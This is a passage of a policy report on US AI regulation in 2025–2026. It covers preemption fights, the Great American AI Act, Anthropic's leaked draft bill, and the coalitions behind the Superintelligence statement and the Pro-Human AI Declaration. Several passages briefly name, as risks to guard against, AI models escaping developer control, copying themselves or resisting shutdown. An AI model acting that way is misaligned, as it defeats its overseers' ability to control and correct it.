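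Supporters of preemption regretted the result. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* called it a choice of "fragmentation over coherence", because developers would still have to follow different rules in different states. That fall, supporters tried again to pass preemption, this time in the annual defense bill. Technology companies and the White House pushed for it, but House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) counted the failure as the White House's second major defeat on AI policy in Congress that year.

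### The Great American AI Act

The earlier proposals had offered almost nothing in exchange for blocking state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered federal safety rules in return. Their draft of the Great American AI Act applied its main safety duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Licensed outside auditors would check the companies' work under rules written by a federal agency.

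In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people use or deploy one.

The ethics institutes AI Now and Data & Society joined unions and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, to oppose the draft on June 18. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), explains why the line between development and deployment is hard to draw. Suppose a state forbids chatbots from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The rule governs the chatbot's use, but the company complies mainly by training the model differently, and training is development. The same is true of a rule against software that denies loans because of race. A company could therefore ask a court to throw out either rule.

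Bullock reaches a similar conclusion from case law. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law already regulated. Courts might treat a rule on deployed chatbots the same way if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. He thinks the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and a Colorado law on automated decisions.

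The signatories added that an attorney general with a small budget might drop a case against a rich company rather than litigate for years. That could happen regardless of how judges would read the draft.

Safety groups used arguments that ethicists could have made. ARI warns in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that the draft threatens laws protecting workers, creative professionals and vulnerable groups. ARI had a tactical reason to argue this, because more legislators care about children and jobs than about rogue AI. But the argument is sound regardless, and it shows how one broad clause gave both communities a shared interest.

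The AFL-CIO union federation and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the draft's preemption, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). House Democrats' commission on AI said the bill did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Scalise, who favors preemption, said he would look to a different committee chairman for a bill. More than 200 state lawmakers of both parties, from 42 states, asked Congress to reject the draft's preemption (MacKenzie, in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*). The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft had too little support from either party's leaders to pass, whether or not the ethicists backed it.

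### Who signed the September letter?

By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The bill would also let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would override state AI laws as well.

On September 16, eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, 20 organizations and five individuals, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Bores, wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies. They also wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed.

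The table compares this letter with the two that opposed preemption.

| | May 2025: against the ten-year ban | June 2026: against the Great American AI Act | September 2026: for federal safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 141 organizations | About 140, mostly organizations | 20 organizations, 5 individuals |
| Ethics institutes | DAIR, Data & Society | AI Now, Data & Society | None |
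| Safety groups include | ARI, Encode | Alliance for Secure AI | ARI, Encode, Alliance for Secure AI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Future of Life Institute |
| Labor unions include | SEIU, National Nurses United | SEIU, Communications Workers of America | None |

Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, the Economic Security Project's action group and Demand Progress (or its action group) signed all three letters. These four work mainly on consumer protection, children's media use, economic policy and digital rights rather than AI ethics or AI safety, so they can support either community without taking a side in its disputes with the other. Eight of the 20 organizations on the September letter had also signed the June letter.

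The content is a more likely reason for the much shorter September list than a lack of time, because the 2025 letter appeared within days of the committee's vote. The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", which many ethicists do not accept. The further measures they said Congress should consider included protections for whistleblowers and for children who use chatbots, but nothing on discrimination or workers' rights.

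Ethicists had been in a similar position with the 2023 pause letter, agreeing with some of its demands but objecting to its premise. AI Now's opposition to preemption is compatible with the September letter's third demand, and DAIR had also opposed the 2025 ban. But the list of names doesn't show whether anyone invited these institutes to sign, so their absence doesn't mean they refused.

Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed a warning about existential risk. In 2023, the public warnings had come mostly from AI researchers and executives. Safety groups had found new allies among consumer and family groups rather than ethics institutes.

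### Anthropic's draft bill

A month later, safety groups were fighting a company that many of them had considered the most sympathetic in the industry. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026).

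To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the judge would have to consider how blocking the model could harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. For example, if blocking a model would cost its developer and users $500 million, and releasing it carried a 5% chance of $50 billion in damage, the expected damage from release would be $2.5 billion, five times the cost of blocking. A judge might still weigh both figures, but the draft would only require the judge to consider the $500 million.

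Critics also objected to the rules for auditors in Anthropic's draft. Auditors could certify themselves and take payment from the company they were checking, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock warned that these auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had developed from their June draft, would require auditors to have a license. Hashim acknowledges that Anthropic's draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

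Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft had gone to only a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He said the damage threshold came from California law, though he agreed that it was time to reconsider it. In California, however, the threshold helps define which risks a company must write about, while in Anthropic's draft it would limit when the government could act. Cimino also said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

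Cimino compared emergency powers over AI to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects the comparison because a mistake with advanced AI could be permanent. He wants the government to block a model first and argue about it in court afterward. Cimino is right that officials could abuse this power, and Mowshowitz also takes that danger seriously. They disagree about whether such abuse would be worse than failing to stop a dangerous model in time.

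The backlash against the draft is evidence against the accusation that safety advocates merely serve AI companies. Encode's general counsel said the draft made him "viscerally angry", and other advocates attacked it within days. The draft is also more consistent with Legum's complaint that Anthropic wants too little regulation than with Sacks's complaint that it wants too much.

Ethicists had less reason to join this fight because Anthropic's draft left state civil rights and child-safety laws alone and mainly preempted the state laws that safety groups had campaigned for.

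### Where do the federal bills stand?

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would set national rules for transparency, independent audits and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026).

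The Senate negotiators had looked more likely to succeed. In September, sources told Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) that theirs was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. But within a day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns about the talks (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl's sources, later reported that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

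This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed will expire. House Democrats' AI commission had promised its own proposal by the end of 2026 in case the party won the midterm elections, and the party did win. Anyone who wants a federal law next year will probably have to start again with different people in charge.

### Would the alliance survive a narrower bill?

Opposing preemption is easier than writing a law because its opponents don't have to agree on what matters most. A state might have one law on biased hiring software, another on chatbots for children and a third on catastrophic risks. If Congress tries to override all three, civil rights groups, parents and safety groups will all object, each to protect a different law. If it overrides only the third, the first two groups lose their strongest reason to object. Safety groups may then accept the override if the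 federal replacement is stronger than the state law.

Bullock writes that an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community would probably have supported the June draft or become neutral if it had clearly replaced only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. He expects the same of some other opponents, including child-safety advocates. He considered the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, and opposed it only because its preemption of state laws was so broad.

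The June signatories demanded more. They wanted Congress to provide much stronger protection than state laws in every area it took over. They also complained that the draft's audits and transparency rules would not require any company to make its product safe. A bill that satisfied Bullock could therefore leave AI Now and the unions opposed or indifferent.

The FRONTIER Act comes close to testing this. According to Hashim, it overrides state laws on frontier AI but explicitly leaves child-safety laws alone. Some safety advocates now judge weaker bills against it. The September letter's signatories still asked Congress to let states go further than federal law, so safety groups have not collectively accepted the trade. If Trahan's updated bill offers them stronger rules, they will have to choose between those rules and the wider coalition.

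The coalition helps safety groups because their allies are more powerful than they are. Bullock observes that child-safety laws have influential supporters, and that overriding those laws in exchange for a bill without child-safety provisions makes no political sense. A legislator who would ignore a warning about rogue AI may hesitate to anger parents. Ethicists benefit too, because safety groups can reach Republicans who care more about national security than about discrimination.

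### Did distrust cost anyone a law?

SB 1047 is the bill that distrust between ethicists and safety groups is most likely to have helped defeat. Lofgren argued that it distracted from present harms, and some of Newsom's objections resembled the ethicists' own. But the bill had passed both houses, and the veto was Newsom's decision. He later signed a weaker bill from mostly the same organizers and vetoed the unions' bill on workplace software. His dislike of costly rules explains all three decisions, whereas the distrust could explain only the SB 1047 veto.

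Campaigns against present harms have failed for similar reasons. AB 2930 failed in California the same year as SB 1047. Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic bias with one that Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. Companies, trade associations and politicians who share the companies' fears have opposed the communities' bills more consistently than the communities have opposed each other's, which suggests that distrust is not the main problem.

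The split may still have kept the communities from proposing some bills together. A single bill could have combined SB 1047's audits with AB 2930's rules on automated decisions, and unions, civil rights groups and safety groups could have campaigned for it together. It would also have given companies more to oppose, and Newsom vetoed narrower bills. In 2025, Gonzalez, Hester and other state legislators wrote a call for oversight with Marcus that covered the dangers of deepfakes, exploited workers and attacks on critical infrastructure.

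| Measure | Supporters | Opponents or absentees | Main reasons given | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety groups, Marcus, actors' union | Most large AI companies, some Democrats; ethics institutes not sponsors | Prevent catastrophe; protect innovation and deal with present harms | Newsom's veto |
| Ten-year ban on state laws (2025) | Technology companies, White House | Ethics, safety, labor and civil rights groups; many Republicans | Avoid conflicting rules; keep states' protections | Blackburn left the deal |
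| SB 53 (2025) | Safety groups, Anthropic | Business associations; ethics institutes not sponsors | Make companies disclose risks; avoid extra burdens | Milder duties, Newsom's signature |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Safety groups, parents | Technology companies and investors | Prevent severe harm; avoid different rules in each state | Hochul signed after weakening it |
| Great American AI Act draft (2026) | Obernolte, Trahan | Ethics, safety, labor and civil liberties groups | National safety rules; keep states' protections | Both parties divided; partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
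| Senate negotiators' bill (2026) | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Cantwell raised concerns; safety groups wanted states free to go further | Prevent catastrophe; protect stronger state laws | Unfinished; Anthropic's objections reportedly delayed it |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Anthropic | Safety advocates | National standard with court review; too hard to block a model | Anthropic promised revisions |

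## Have the communities signed the same public statements?

Signing a statement is easier than backing a bill, because a statement doesn't have to specify who enforces a rule or which state laws it overrides. Since its 2023 pause letter, the Future of Life Institute has organized two large statements, the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. Meredith Whittaker, who once called existential risk a ghost story, signed the Declaration, but most other well-known AI ethicists and skeptics did not. The safety movement instead gained unions, churches and conservatives as allies, many of whom want the same rules for their own reasons.

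### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. An introduction describes superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks, and lists concerns ranging from lost jobs and civil liberties to extinction. The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

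The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. According to *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), the institute wanted Bannon and Beck to sign so that it could reach President Trump's supporters. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that earlier arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds".

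O'Brien named no leading AI ethicist or skeptic among the signatories. Some may still have signed, but ethicists and skeptics had the same reasons to hesitate as with the pause letter. O'Brien pointed out that the companies pursuing superintelligence sometimes exaggerate what their products can do. Tegmark agreed that much of AI was overhyped but said it had still advanced faster than most people predicted. The mathematical results of 2026 support his claim about the pace of progress.

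A skeptic could also have signed without accepting much restriction on AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, notes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that if superintelligence is many years away, the ban would hardly affect AI development until then. But Emily Bender and Alex Hanna object mainly to the message that superintelligence is coming, rather than to the ban's practical effects.

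The most detailed criticism came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worries about overregulation. By Mowshowitz's account, Ball argued that enforcing the ban would require a global body with almost unchecked power. He also didn't see how researchers could continue the work needed to show that superintelligence was safe. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that a child labor ban is much easier to enforce. He has a point, since an inspector can see a child in a factory but can't easily tell which training run will produce a superintelligence. But nobody had yet written the policy he was criticizing, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, acknowledged that the statement was not a detailed proposal.

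The statement also divided people who work on AI safety. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates those who accept a race to superintelligence and want to win it from those who don't want anyone to race. Several AI executives had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, which contained no demand that they stop anything. The post's author invited the chief executives of the leading American AI companies to sign the new statement, but none did.

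### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute gave other groups more say in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In January 2026 about 90 people met in New Orleans to agree on its principles. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives. Tegmark had invited them after testing the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. The guests had not known who else was coming, and the institute has kept the guest list private.

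In 2017 the institute had held a similar conference at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles for AI research that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. This time the institute invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that companies end up dominating such meetings because of their size and money. Ethicists had complained of the same thing in 2023.

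Even the least popular principle got 94% approval from attendees, so only about five people opposed it. That is impressive agreement for a group that included both Bannon's associates and left-wing organizers. But Tegmark had chosen the guests, and people who reject the institute's whole approach probably would not have come.

The declaration has 33 principles under five themes, according to the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34, but the published text has 33. According to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 908 individuals and 313 organizations have signed. The industry was absent from the drafting, but Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is one of the signatories.

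These totals are a poor guide to the coalition's strength. The organizations include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, but also a travel website, and several names appear twice. The institute also gave reporters the impression that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, had signed. According to a correction in Nguyen's article, the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

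Signatories to the New Orleans version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) agree only with the "spirit" of its principles, not necessarily with every word. The institute's name is the only one on the preamble, which condemns a "race to replace" people.

### Whose demands are in the Declaration?

The table sorts some of the principles by the community that has pushed hardest for them. The sorting is rough, because both communities want independent oversight, and parents' groups have probably done more than either community for the rules on children.

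| Theme | Closer to AI ethics | Closer to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Companies must be honest about what their systems can do | No race to superintelligence; off-switches; no systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No monopolies or bailouts; democratic support for major changes to work and society | No irreversible limits on humanity's future |
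| Protecting the human experience | No exploitation of children; labels on AI-generated content | Tests of chatbots before release, though for present harms such as suicidal thoughts |
| Human agency and liberty | Rights over personal data | AI should not make people helpless |
| Responsibility and accountability | Legal liability for developers and users; no undue influence over the rules | Criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophes |

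The safety demands are mostly in the first theme, where the principle on superintelligence repeats the October statement almost word for word. The second and fifth themes consist largely of requests that ethicists have made for years. The principle that companies can't blame an AI for what they do with it addresses one of Bender's complaints, and the labels resemble the watermarks that she and her co-authors proposed in 2021.

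Yet the 33 principles leave out much of what AI ethicists study. None mentions discrimination, the low pay of people who label data, or the environmental impact of large models. These omissions may have made the agreement possible, since union organizers and Bannon's allies would have found it harder to agree on racial bias than on protecting children.

### Which ethicists and skeptics signed?

An April 2026 list of signatories, posted with Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), includes several people whose concerns are close to those of AI ethicists. Whittaker is the best known. The others include Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, the privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Much of the Declaration is about corporate power, Whittaker's main subject. Her signature is the best evidence of common ground with AI ethicists, though it doesn't show that she now fears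 superintelligence.

The list does not include Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna, Gary Marcus, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, or their best-known institutional allies, DAIR and AI Now. None of them seems to have published a refusal, so it is unclear whether they objected to the text, objected to the other signatories, or were never invited. The principle on superintelligence could be reason enough for Bender, Hanna and Gebru to decline.

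The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supports *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, but the statement it attached comes closest to a skeptic's reservation. In it, the Institute warns against conceding "the notion that AI adoption is inevitable" and asks people to recognize the technology's limitations. It argues that AI can't replace the experience and hands-on work that many jobs require. It also makes demands that aren't in the 33 principles, including collective bargaining, protection from discriminatory uses of AI and a role for workers in research and development. Bender and Hanna could agree with most of this, which suggests that the Declaration's wording was a bigger obstacle than its policies.

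### How much does the poll show?

The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 1,004 likely American voters alongside the Declaration. Tavern Research conducted it online on February 19 and 20. Respondents chose between two visions of AI, and 80% preferred the one that resembled the Declaration, while 10% preferred the other. Support for the vision resembling the Declaration was 89% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% among those who voted for Trump.

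The wording made the choice easy. The popular vision combined human control, protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, with no stated drawbacks. The other offered fast progress, few rules and reliance on markets to determine what works. Someone who wanted to protect children but feared that heavy regulation would delay new medicines had no suitable option.

Respondents also judged individual principles, and 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists consider it safe, while 9% disagreed. Such surveys tend to overstate support because people are inclined to agree with statements they are shown, especially on subjects they have rarely considered.

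The pollster gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1, so weighting the answers left the survey about as precise as a random sample of 435. The lost precision hardly matters when the result is 80% to 10%. The choice of questions, which the margin of error doesn't cover, matters much more.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an independent October 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Gallup found the same level of support even though its question mentioned slower development, so the institute is probably right that most Americans want stricter rules. The Gallup result doesn't confirm the institute's figures on superintelligence or criminal penalties,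 because the question covered neither. It also doesn't show which danger people had in mind, since a person worried about stolen data and one worried about extinction could both say yes.

### Shared demands and shared reasons

The same ambiguity applies to the coalition, whose members may want the same rule for different purposes. Such a coalition can still win, since a legislator can vote for a law without knowing why each supporter wants it. It is more likely to break up when someone has to write the law's details, because each member will judge them by its own purpose.

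Transhumanism is a good example. The institute's preamble criticizes an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, quoted by Hardin, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace people and families. Gebru and Torres also condemn transhumanism, but because of its roots in eugenics. Jaan Tallinn, whom they cite as an example of TESCREAL's influence, signed the Declaration.

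A union can support human control over AI simply because it wants to protect its members' jobs. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) describes an April gathering with Senator Bernie Sanders where union leaders attacked "AI oligarchs" for wanting to replace workers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

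Some allies share the safety movement's reasons, at least partly. Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America and attended the meeting, told Nguyen that Altman and Musk no longer even react to an existential threat to humanity. He also mentioned inequality and the psychological effects of life online. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, was more tactical. She couldn't attend the meeting but helped draft the Declaration, and she described the result as an alliance of political opponents that could put more pressure on lawmakers than her union could alone.

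Age checks can strain such an alliance. Many of its members want to keep children away from manipulative chatbots, but a company can only do that if it knows who is a child. Spitfire News reported that at a March town hall in Manhattan held by Humans First, a group that had signed the Declaration, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they were worried about mass surveillance. The group was also promoting a Florida bill that would bar children from having accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's permission. The reporter warned that such a law would probably require adults to upload identity documents too. Members who joined out of concern for privacy may object to that requirement even if others accept it to protect families.

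### Did safety advocates go around the ethicists?

The communities have mostly signed the same public statements. Safety advocates used to work mainly through researchers, executives and officials, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says they excluded the public by design. When they looked for a larger constituency, they found groups with far more members and votes than any ethics institute has. The 2025 fight over state AI laws had already shown them potential allies, including the religious conservatives and right-wing populists described in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

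The Future of Life Institute says it later brought more than 650 leaders and advocates to Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly.

The coalition bypassed the ethicists without necessarily rejecting them. The Declaration adopts several of their demands, and Whittaker and Bracy signed it. But the coalition took up these demands without working with the leading ethics institutes, so it has nobody with comparable experience of discrimination by automated systems to notice that the subject is missing.

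### Has the alliance with Bannon created new distrust?

The clearest evidence comes from Humans First, which is separate from the Future of Life Institute but overlaps with its coalition. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* show, attended the New Orleans meeting and became a senior fellow at Humans First. At the Manhattan town hall, three organizers with backgrounds on the left spoke to a mostly liberal audience while Allen sat in a back corner.

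A Spitfire News reporter was uneasy about this arrangement. The reporter argued that the Trump administration would enforce any new federal law and that officials such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, could enforce state ones, so people on the left would have little say in how the laws worked. The reporter also found that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First, and recalled the accusation that warnings of extinction are a smokescreen for large AI companies. The reporter did not go as far as saying that the companies had fooled everyone, and praised the people who came. Still, the alliance gave the reporter, who is on the left, a second reason to distrust the safety movement, besides its funding.

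The right was suspicious too. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that David Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play" on X during the town hall. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* used the same phrase for effective altruism's policy agenda and described Humans First as a fake grassroots movement built to win over conservatives.

A month after the town hall, Humans First gave up on uniting left and right and rebranded itself as a conservative organization. Its leader was Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. "In theory, it was a great idea," she says in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), but she found that the two sides work in completely different ways. She also denies taking money from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had funded the Center for AI Safety,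 and says Humans First was independent by the time she joined. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. Safety researchers had long wanted something similar, but this request came from an openly partisan group.

One failed experiment doesn't mean the Declaration's coalition will also split. The distrust on record comes from a journalist and opponents of regulation, and no leading ethicist appears to have cited Bannon as a reason for staying away. Still, an ethicist who works on discrimination would have an understandable reason not to appear beside him, and the alliance may have made it harder for the safety movement to win such people over later.

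The effect was the opposite for at least one signatory from the left. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy complains that progressives' work on AI "lacks soul" because it concentrates on economic structures and avoids the question of what it means to be human. She writes that the most compelling argument for regulating AI she had heard came from Steve Bannon.
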